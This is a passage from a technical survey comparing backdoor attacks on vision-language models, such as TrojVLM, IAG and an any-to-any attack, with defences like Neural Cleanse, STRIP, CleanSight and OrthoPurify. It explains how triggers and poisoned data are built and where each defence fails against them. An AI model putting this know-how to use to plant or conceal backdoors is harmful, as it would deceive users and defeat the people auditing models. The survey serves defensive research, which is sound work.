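Results for adapted attacks depend heavily on who adapts them and how. Li and colleagues adapted TrojVLM to 100 target objects for visual grounding. On RefCoco, their version succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for their own attack, IAG. Lin and colleagues' version of TrojVLM reached 97.57% on its training pairs. Both TrojVLM figures can be correct because the tasks and numbers of targets differ, but they are weak evidence of what TrojVLM's designers could have achieved with several targets. In both papers, the researchers who proposed the new attack also set the conditions under which it outperformed TrojVLM.

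The 92.00% success rate with a visible picture as the trigger overstates the backdoor's effect, because the clean model already reaches 43.33% with such a trigger, more than IAG achieved on held-out pairs with its reconstruction loss. The 86.00% success rate with a noise trigger is a better measure of that effect.

### How new the held-out captions are

Lin and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from TinyImageNet and split them into one set for poisoning and one for testing. They describe the split as one between pictures, and mention no split between classes. TinyImageNet has only 200 classes, so many of the test pictures probably show a kind of object that also appeared in the poisoned data. If the pictures were a random sample with equally common classes, and half of them went into poisoning, the chance that a test picture's class was missing from that half would be about

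$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{500}\approx 8\%.$$

For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

This overlap matters because the similarity test is lenient about details. Suppose the model had only memorized a caption for one pig during training and repeated it for every trigger that resembled a pig. Many of these outputs would probably pass, even though the model would be choosing from stored captions, as in an N-to-N attack with several hundred targets.

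A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Lin and colleagues took 200 captions from Flickr8k as targets, generated a picture for each with a text-to-image model, and computed triggers from those pictures. The ASR was 83.68% for the stronger noise and 89.15% for the patch. These targets describe whole scenes rather than single objects. For example, one describes a golden retriever standing in the snow in front of a house. With the stronger noise, the model described a golden retriever on a snowy surface, with a house and trees behind it. A stored caption about a dog would be unlikely to also include the snow and the house.

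It would still be useful to test the attack with entire classes left out of the poisoned data. A success rate near 86% on those classes would be strong evidence for a general rule. A sharp drop would suggest that the model relies on the kinds of objects paired with the backdoor in the poisoned data. Comparing each output with the nearest caption in that data would also reveal copying directly.

### What remains fixed

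The three parts of the fixed-target assumption come apart differently in these attacks:

| Attack | Closed list | Fixed pairing | Uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAttack | yes | yes | yes, for each trigger |
| Phantasia | no | yes, with a question | no |
| IAG | no | partly | no |
| Any-to-any | no | partly | yes, for each chosen caption |

The any-to-any attack is the only one of the four in which the attacker can both pick a new text after training and get roughly that text on almost any photograph. Something nevertheless stays fixed. Let $r$ be the picture behind the trigger and $F_0$ the clean model. The backdoor then amounts to

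$$F(T_r(I))\approx F_0(r),$$

which means that the model writes what a clean model would have written about $r$. The attacker settles this rule before training and can't change it later. What they can change is $r$. In *Phantasia* the rule is also fixed, but the only thing that varies is the user's photograph, so the freedom is of no use to the attacker.

The any-to-any attack therefore replaces the fixed target with a fixed rule. Marksman also follows a fixed rule, which is to return whichever label the attacker asks for, but on TinyImageNet it can produce only 200 labels, all of which the attacker used in training. The any-to-any attack can produce whatever the model is able to write about a picture. However, it always replaces the whole caption, so an attacker who later decides to insert an advertisement into an otherwise accurate caption, or to make the model refuse a request, would need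 a different backdoor.

The trigger can also change after training, even if the target stays the same. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model whose backdoor responds to a word in the prompt, then computes an image perturbation that produces the same output without changing the model.

### Meaning without exact wording

The rule also limits how precisely the attacker can control the text. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the target is a sleeping pig with a mostly white coat, but with the fainter of their two noise triggers, the model described a pig with a "dark, glossy coat". The similarity was 0.92, and a human judge also counted the output as a success. The difference hardly matters if the attacker just wants a pig in the caption, but it would be a failure if the attack required a particular name, number or sentence.

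MTAttack pushes its triggers apart so that the model can't mistake one for another. The any-to-any attack can't do this, because each trigger has to resemble the target picture in feature space, and similar pictures have similar features. A white pig and a dark pig will therefore have neighbouring triggers. When the model makes a mistake, it should tend to write something close to the target. Such errors are a milder form of the interference in N-to-N attacks. An ASR based on similarity doesn't show how finely the model distinguishes such neighbours, so a confusion rate for nearly identical targets would be a natural addition.

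Every target also needs a reference picture. If none exists, Lin and colleagues generate one from the caption, which works for scenes such as people around a table or a climber on a rock face. But many texts that an attacker might want do not describe a scene. Lin and colleagues motivate the attack with a model that presents an unhealthy product as beneficial, or that attaches disinformation to an unrelated event. A picture of the product would not by itself make the model recommend it. The experiments cover only descriptions of what a picture shows, so they do not justify the word "any" in the attack's name.

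The main advantage of choosing targets after training is that the attacker only needs to submit an image to use a new target. With a fixed pairing, the attacker would have to get new examples into the victim's data and wait for the victim to train again. Lin and colleagues also stress that retraining a large VLM for each new target would be prohibitively expensive, but in their own experiments, fine-tuning a poisoned LLaVA took about 20 minutes, while computing one concealed trigger took between 5 and 27 minutes.

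The concealed triggers depend on a public encoder whose features are close enough to the victim model's. When Lin and colleagues computed triggers without fitting them to a particular victim, the stronger noise still succeeded 80.33% of the time on LLaVA, 74.33% on Qwen-VL and 78.00% on MiniGPT-v2. All three models are open. The experiments do not include a closed model, whose encoder an attacker would have to guess.

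## Defences that expect a fixed target, and defences that do not

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target, so they have to look for regularities that backdoors leave behind. In classifiers, many of these regularities come from the fixed-target assumption: the list of labels is short, each trigger belongs to one label, and the trigger produces that label on any image. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures, which are among the best-known classifier defences, each rely on a different part of this assumption.

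### One search for each label

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, examines a finished classifier. For each label $c$, it searches for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $k$ to put there. Over a set of ordinary images, the search minimizes

$$\sum_{I}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot I+m\odot k),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small if the pattern turns every image into class $c$, and the second is small if the mask covers few pixels. Such a pattern exists for every label, because a large enough picture of an airplane will turn any image into an airplane. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to "airplane", however, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

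The defender then compares the $K$ masks. Suppose that the masks for ten labels cover 12, 78, 84, 88, 90, 94, 96, 101, 105 and 112 pixels. The median is 92, and the median distance from it is 8.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and uses the result, 12.6 pixels, as its unit. It flags any label whose mask is more than two units below the median. The 12-pixel mask is 6.3 units below, while no other mask is more than 1.6 units away.

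This procedure needs all three parts of the fixed-target assumption: a list of labels to go through, one pattern that leads to one label on every image, and a majority of labels without backdoors for comparison. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves only one class of images to any given label, so the search finds no small pattern that works on every image. Marksman makes every label a target, so none stands out in the comparison.

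### A prediction that does not change

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues also published in 2019, examines each input as it arrives by overlaying several clean images on it, one at a time, and recording the classifier's predictions. Overlaying a ship or a truck on an ordinary picture of a cat changes the prediction or makes the classifier less certain, but if the picture contains a trigger for "airplane" that survives the blending, the classifier returns "airplane" each time.

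STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions. If $p_n(c)$ is the probability of label $c$ for the $n$-th of $N$ blends, then

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_n(c)\log_2 p_n(c).$$

With ten labels, $H$ is 3.3 bits if the classifier is completely undecided, and about 0.11 bits if it gives one label a probability of 99% every time and spreads the rest evenly. The defender flags inputs whose entropy is lower than that of almost all clean images.

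STRIP requires only that the model's prediction for a triggered input stay the same when other images are blended into it. It does not test each label or require the target in advance. An all-to-all attack lacks this consistency because blending in another image can change the apparent class and therefore the target.

### Poisoned examples along one line

Tran, Li and Madry's spectral signatures method (2018) examines the training data. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and collects the feature vectors of all images with the same label. If some of these images are poisoned, the vectors form two groups and often vary most along the line joining the groups.

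Take the earlier example in which the attacker relabels 500 triggered CIFAR-10 images as airplanes. The label "airplane" then covers 5,000 real airplanes and 500 other things, so the poisoned share is $\varepsilon=1/11$. Suppose that the features within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the two group averages are 5 apart. Along the line between them, the variance is

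$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,5^2\approx 3.07,$$

while in every other direction it is 1. The defender finds this line with a singular value decomposition, which lists the main directions of a set of vectors in order of importance. Each image then gets a score, the square of its distance from the overall average along the line. The average score is about 21.7 for the poisoned images and 1.2 for the airplanes. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

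This method needs a closed list of labels, because it uses them to sort the images into groups, but it does not need all triggered images to produce the same output. Under an all-to-all attack, the images labelled "airplane" would still include a group of triggered images from one other class.

| Defence | Needs a closed list | Needs a fixed pairing | Needs uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | yes | yes | yes |
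| STRIP | no | no | yes |
| Spectral signatures | yes | yes, in the training data | no |

### Captions have no list to search

Neural Cleanse runs one trigger search for each of a classifier's $K$ classes, but a captioning model has no fixed set of classes. Searching once for each of $10^{20}$ sensible captions, the low estimate given earlier, would take about three trillion years at one search per second. A defender can search for a trigger that produces a particular slogan, but only after guessing that the slogan is the target.

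Even a correct guess at the target caption would not help much against the any-to-any attack. A small picture of any scene the model can describe is a trigger, so the search would find a small trigger for every caption the defender tried, and no caption would stand out. It would be more useful to check whether the same captions need larger triggers in a clean model.

An attack can have a fixed target even when the model it alters has no classes. BadVision (Liu and Zhang, 2025) alters only the vision encoder and uses a preset picture as its target. The encoder outputs feature vectors rather than labels, so a defender who examines it has no classes on which to run the $K$ searches. The defender could still search for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same features, whatever those features represent.

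Spectral signatures has a similar problem. If every poisoned example has the same slogan as its caption, the defender can find them by sorting the captions and does not need the features. In the any-to-any attack, each poisoned example can have a different caption, so the defender has to search the whole dataset as one group. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the extra variance in the example above then falls from 2.07 to 0.25, and ordinary differences between images, such as those between beaches and kitchens, could easily hide it. However, the poisoned images all contain a second picture, so some trace of them may remain in the features.

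STRIP carries over best to the any-to-any attack. For each caption the attacker chooses, the attack produces the same output whatever the image, so blending other photographs into a triggered image should change the caption less than it would for a clean image, provided the trigger survives the blending. A faint noise trigger may not survive being blended at half strength.

### Text that repeats and text that does not fit

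When the target is fixed text, a defender can look for that text in the output. Tran and Nguyen adapted two older defences for this purpose and concluded that researchers had greatly overestimated how well attacks on VLMs were hidden. Both adaptations use *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text $s$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t})\Big).$$

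If the language model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

STRIP-P is a version of STRIP for generated text. It blends the suspect image in equal parts with each of five other images, asks the VLM the same question about each blend, and calculates the perplexity of each answer. A clean image should produce varied answers with varied perplexities, while an image containing a trigger for a fixed sentence should produce that sentence each time.

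The paper describes STRIP-P's final step as taking the variance of the five perplexities, but its algorithm returns their mean. The variance would show whether the answers stay the same, which is what STRIP is meant to detect. Because the mean shows only how predictable the answers are, a model that wrote five different but very ordinary captions could look suspicious. Tran and Nguyen report that STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for AnyDoor and Shadowcast. AnyDoor leaves training unchanged, so only the Shadowcast result concerns a model whose training an attacker had tampered with.

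ONION-R looks for words that do not fit. The original ONION method finds trigger words in a user's prompt by checking how much the perplexity drops when it removes each word. ONION-R applies the same score to the VLM's output:

$$F_i=\mathrm{PPL}(s)-\mathrm{PPL}(s\text{ without word }i).$$

It then works as follows:

1. If the perplexity of the whole output is below a threshold, ONION-R accepts the output.
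2. Otherwise it calculates $F_i$ for every word. If all the scores have the same sign, it stops, because Tran and Nguyen found this pattern in ordinary sentences.
3. If the signs differ, it removes the word with the highest score and returns to the first step.
4. At the end, it also deletes everything between the first and last words that it removed, in case parts of an inserted phrase are left.

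Suppose the output is "a brown dog banana runs along a beach", with a perplexity of 400, and the threshold is 100. Without "banana", the perplexity is 60, so the word's score is 340. Without "dog", the perplexity is 420, so the score is −20. ONION-R removes "banana" and accepts what remains. The last step is for longer insertions, because once a few words of a phrase are gone, the others may no longer look unusual on their own.

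ONION-R lowered the ASR of TrojVLM from 98.20% to 1.80%, and that of VLOOD from 93.20% to 2.90%. It is best suited to attacks like these, which insert a phrase into the output. The drops may slightly overstate its effectiveness. If an output counts as a success only when it contains the whole phrase, deleting one word makes the attack fail, even if the user still sees the rest. Tran and Nguyen also do not report how often ONION-R damages the captions of clean images.

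The two tests catch different kinds of fixed text. ONION-R would not flag a complete refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", because it reads naturally, but STRIP-P can detect it because it stays the same from one blend to the next. An inserted advertisement may pass STRIP-P if the caption around it changes enough, but ONION-R can detect it because its words do not fit the surrounding text. Answers that depend on the image are harder for both tests to catch.

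### What the any-to-any attack was tested against

Lin and colleagues report that the any-to-any attack remained effective under several classical defences. They tested input transformations, which alter an image before the model processes it, and two methods that work inside the model. Hidden State Forensics checks a model's internal activations for abnormal patterns, and it detected the attack at most 7.5% of the time. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's attention, which lowered the attack success rate only from 92.00% to 89.33%.

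If these rates come from 300 outputs, as the percentages suggest, they differ by eight captions, which could be due to chance. The starting rate matches the one for the visible trigger picture. A clean model often describes that picture too, so even a defence that removed the backdoor completely would leave the ASR at about 43%.

Lin and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse does not suit their attack, but they did not run it. Their argument is sound for the original Neural Cleanse, which needs a list of targets, but it does not rule out defences that compare the suspect model with a clean one.

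For example, a defender could give every image to both the suspect model and its public pretrained version, and compare the captions. A clean model rarely writes anything close to the target of a concealed trigger, so the captions should nearly always differ when an image contains the trigger. This would roughly double the compute needed for each query, and legitimate fine-tuning can also make the captions differ.

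### Attention that moves to the trigger

Three defences from 2026 look for traces of a backdoor inside the model. None requires knowledge of the target, and each compares the suspect model or its inputs with a clean reference.

When a language model generates a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, including those of the image and the prompt. In the middle layers of a VLM, the image tokens normally get much less weight than the text. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that when the image contained a trigger, the image tokens got more weight than the text, and those with the most weight lay where the trigger was. They call this *attention stealing*.

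An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this attention helps cause the backdoor's effect. Distorting the pixels of triggered images lowered LLaVA's ASR only slightly, but spreading the attention evenly over the image tokens, with the pixels unchanged, stopped the backdoor from working.

Their defence, CleanSight, checks each input in a few middle layers, where the model combines image and text. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it calculates the ratio

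$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\text{attention on image tokens}}{\text{attention on prompt tokens}}.$$

The defender collects these ratios for 200 clean inputs and records the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each. For a new input with ratios $s$, the distance from normal is

$$d(s)=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .$$

CleanSight flags an input if $d(s)$ exceeds the 99th percentile for clean inputs. It then finds the image tokens that get more than a set amount of attention from any head and blocks the later layers from using them.

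Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on LLaVA-1.5-7B with six attacks: a patch, a blended image, WaNet, TrojVLM, VLOOD and ISSBA, which hides a string of text in each image. They poisoned half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples. With CleanSight, the highest attack success rate (ASR) across two captioning and two question-answering datasets was 4.74%. Defences that clean up the pixels did much worse. ZIP, which blurs an image and restores it with a diffusion model, still left the patch attack with an ASR of 80.47% on VQAv2.

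CleanSight also worked when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, or about 30, reducing the patch's ASR from 100% to 0%. *BackdoorVLM* found that a patch almost always failed on LLaVA at about the same poisoning rate, so the rate alone cannot explain that failure. The attacker in the CleanSight experiments controlled the fine-tuning, which may account for the difference. Attackers who knew about CleanSight and trained against it reached an ASR of at most 7.4%.

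On flagged inputs, CleanSight may block most of the image. Its threshold is so low that all 576 of LLaVA's image tokens would exceed it if they evenly shared just 6% of one head's attention. Applying the defence to every input, flagged or not, lowered the VQA score from 62.63 to 52.47 for a model with a patch backdoor, so detection matters a great deal for normal use. However, blocking a random 90% of the image tokens left the patch's ASR at 100%, so removing many tokens is not enough to stop the attack.

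Zhang and colleagues describe performance on clean inputs as almost identical to the undefended model's, which is true in most settings but not for the VLOOD attack. With VLOOD, CIDEr on Flickr8k fell from 104.16 to 85.91, and the OK-VQA score fell from 66.54 to 53.26.

### Restoring the fragile parts of the projector

CleanSight leaves the backdoor in the model and has to run on every query. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the model once, before anyone uses it. It assumes that the backdoor is in the projector and that the defender has the original pretrained projector.

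Perturb-Select-Restore relies on a property called *projection fragility*. Small changes to a projector's weights, chosen to raise the loss on clean examples as much as possible, raised it more for projectors with a backdoor than for a clean one. This held for both captioning and question answering, in tests with three attacks and 64 clean examples per task.

To find the fragile parts, the method treats each output channel of a projector layer separately. A channel is one of the numbers that the layer passes on. If $u_i$ is its value, the method temporarily replaces it with

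$$\tilde u_i=\theta_i(1+\delta_i)\,u_i,\qquad 0\le\theta_i\le 1,\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon .$$

It alternates between two steps. In one, it chooses the disturbances $\delta$ that raise the loss on clean data the most. In the other, it adjusts the scores $\theta$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}(\theta,0)+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean data. Lowering $\theta_i$ reduces the damage from a channel that reacts strongly to disturbance. The second term discourages the method from switching off channels that the model needs for normal work, and the third pushes down the scores of channels that contribute little. Finally, the method takes a fixed share of channels with the lowest scores in each layer, with 30% as the recommended share, and gives them back their pretrained weights.

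Liu and colleagues tested the repair against the same six kinds of attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 256 clean examples. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to at most 1.70% in every setting. On COCO, CIDEr fell by at most 4.7 points, and for three of the twelve models it rose. VQA scores mostly changed by less than two points, but the score for LLaVA attacked with VLOOD fell from 41.60 to 26.57. Training the attack to survive the repair raised the highest ASR only to 2.94%.

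The choice of channels to restore matters much more for Qwen, whose projector is spread over several modules, than for LLaVA, which has a two-layer projector. On LLaVA with COCO, restoring random channels lowered the patch attack's ASR from 99.38% to 0.66%, slightly better than the 0.84% from restoring the same number of selected channels. On Qwen with COCO, restoring random channels left ASRs between 16% and 68%.

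Restoring every channel would remove any backdoor in the projector, but it would also undo the fine-tuning. On Qwen, it lowered CIDEr to 68.84, compared with 123 to 126 when the method restored 30% of channels. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test backdoors in the vision encoder or the language model, which this repair leaves unchanged.

### Removing the hijacked directions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also started from the pretrained weights but looked at how fine-tuning changed them. If $W_0$ is a pretrained weight matrix and $W_b$ the suspect one, the update is $\Delta W=W_b-W_0$. They used singular value decomposition to find the update's main directions and compared these with those of an update from clean data.

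Most directions in the backdoored update were within 30° of those in the clean update. In each of six attacks, however, one of the five main directions was more than 70° from any direction in the clean update. Yang and colleagues call this *direction hijacking*. The total size of the update hardly changed, so the backdoor seemed to take over a direction that would otherwise have been used for the task.

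A defender has no clean version of the fine-tuned model for comparison, so Yang and colleagues fine-tune the pretrained model for a few steps on a small clean dataset. The result is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle early. After two steps, the hijacked directions found using this model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found using a properly trained clean model.

Their method, OrthoPurify, collects the directions that differ by more than 50° into a matrix $D$ and removes them from the update:

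$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_b-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

If the only hijacked direction were $(1,0)$ and one row of the update were $(3,4)$, the formula would subtract $(3,0)$ and leave $(0,4)$. The formula keeps everything that fine-tuning changed in the other directions.

In tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO and VQAv2, the ASR was 0% for all six attacks. Each test used 512 images, so a true rate of up to about 0.6% could have produced no successes. In one timed test, the repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card with 64 clean examples. An older defence that prunes neurons took more than two and a half hours and left an ASR of 74.2%.

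The repair often improved performance on clean images, raising CIDEr from 107.66 to 130.08 for LLaVA backdoored with TrojVLM. But it sometimes reduced performance, by up to 5.1 points in CIDEr and 8.8 points in the VQA score. Applying the repair to LLaVA models without a backdoor raised CIDEr on COCO from 125.23 to 133.07, so a defender can use it without first proving that a model has a backdoor.

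Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of directions matters. When they removed the same number of main directions chosen at random, the average ASR stayed between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions closest to the clean update left TrojVLM's ASR at 93.36%. Keeping only the hijacked directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on the ordinary part of the update.

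Unlike Perturb-Select-Restore, OrthoPurify has been tried outside the projector. For BadVision, where the backdoor is in the vision encoder, it lowered the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%. The model gave the target output for 2.73% of clean images anyway, so little of the backdoor was left. For LLaVA models with all 7 billion parameters fine-tuned, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% with both a patch and TrojVLM. For one attack that Yang and colleagues designed against their own defence, the defender had to lower the angle threshold from 50° to 20° to bring the ASR to 0%, and a defender would not necessarily know when to lower it.

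### How the three defences compare

Each paper's main results cover 24 combinations of attack, model and dataset. The last three rows give the worst result among them:

| | CleanSight | Perturb-Select-Restore | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 200 | 256 | 64 |
| When it runs | every query | once | once |
| Highest remaining ASR | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Largest fall in CIDEr | 18.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
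| Largest fall in VQA score | 13.3 | 15.0 | 8.8 |

The three papers each trained their own backdoored models, so small differences between the columns mean little. VQA score falls most with VLOOD in every column. All three defences seem to have trouble separating this backdoor from what the model learned for its task.

Results can also change when someone else runs a defence. When Yang and colleagues reran CleanSight, TrojVLM still had an ASR of 11.7%, compared with between 0% and 4.74% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. Results for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data varied even more. On LLaVA with COCO, it lowered the blended attack's ASR to 0.00% in Liu and colleagues' tests but only to 93.16% in Yang and colleagues'. The three papers are not fully independent, since Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng co-wrote all of them.

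### Six triggers and one sentence

None of the three defences assumes a fixed target, but their main tests use the same target text, "you have been hacked lol", for all six attacks. The attacks differ in their triggers, their training, and whether the text replaces the answer or appears inside it.

Yang and colleagues report that OrthoPurify also lowered the ASR to near zero against attacks with several targets. The other two papers include no tests against attacks with several targets, and none of the three papers includes a test against the any-to-any attack. The defences' mechanisms give some reason to expect different results.

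Perturb-Select-Restore may not remove the any-to-any rule. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If these matrices contain the rule, restoring the projector would leave it in place. OrthoPurify can process such matrices, and it lowered the ASR of a patch attack on a LoRA-tuned LLaVA from 100% to 0%. But it may be less effective against the any-to-any rule, which relies on the model's normal ability to describe pictures, so its directions may be closer to those of clean fine-tuning than a fixed slogan's are.

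CleanSight may struggle with any-to-any triggers for a different reason. A trigger for a fixed slogan makes the model neglect the user's prompt, and attention moves from the prompt to the image. An any-to-any trigger still lets the model follow the prompt, but the model describes a different picture from the one the user meant. Attention may then move within the image, which would leave the ratio between image and prompt almost unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TrojVLM, which also preserves much of the normal answer, had the highest ASR against CleanSight on three of the four datasets. They suggest that it shifts attention less than the other attacks do.
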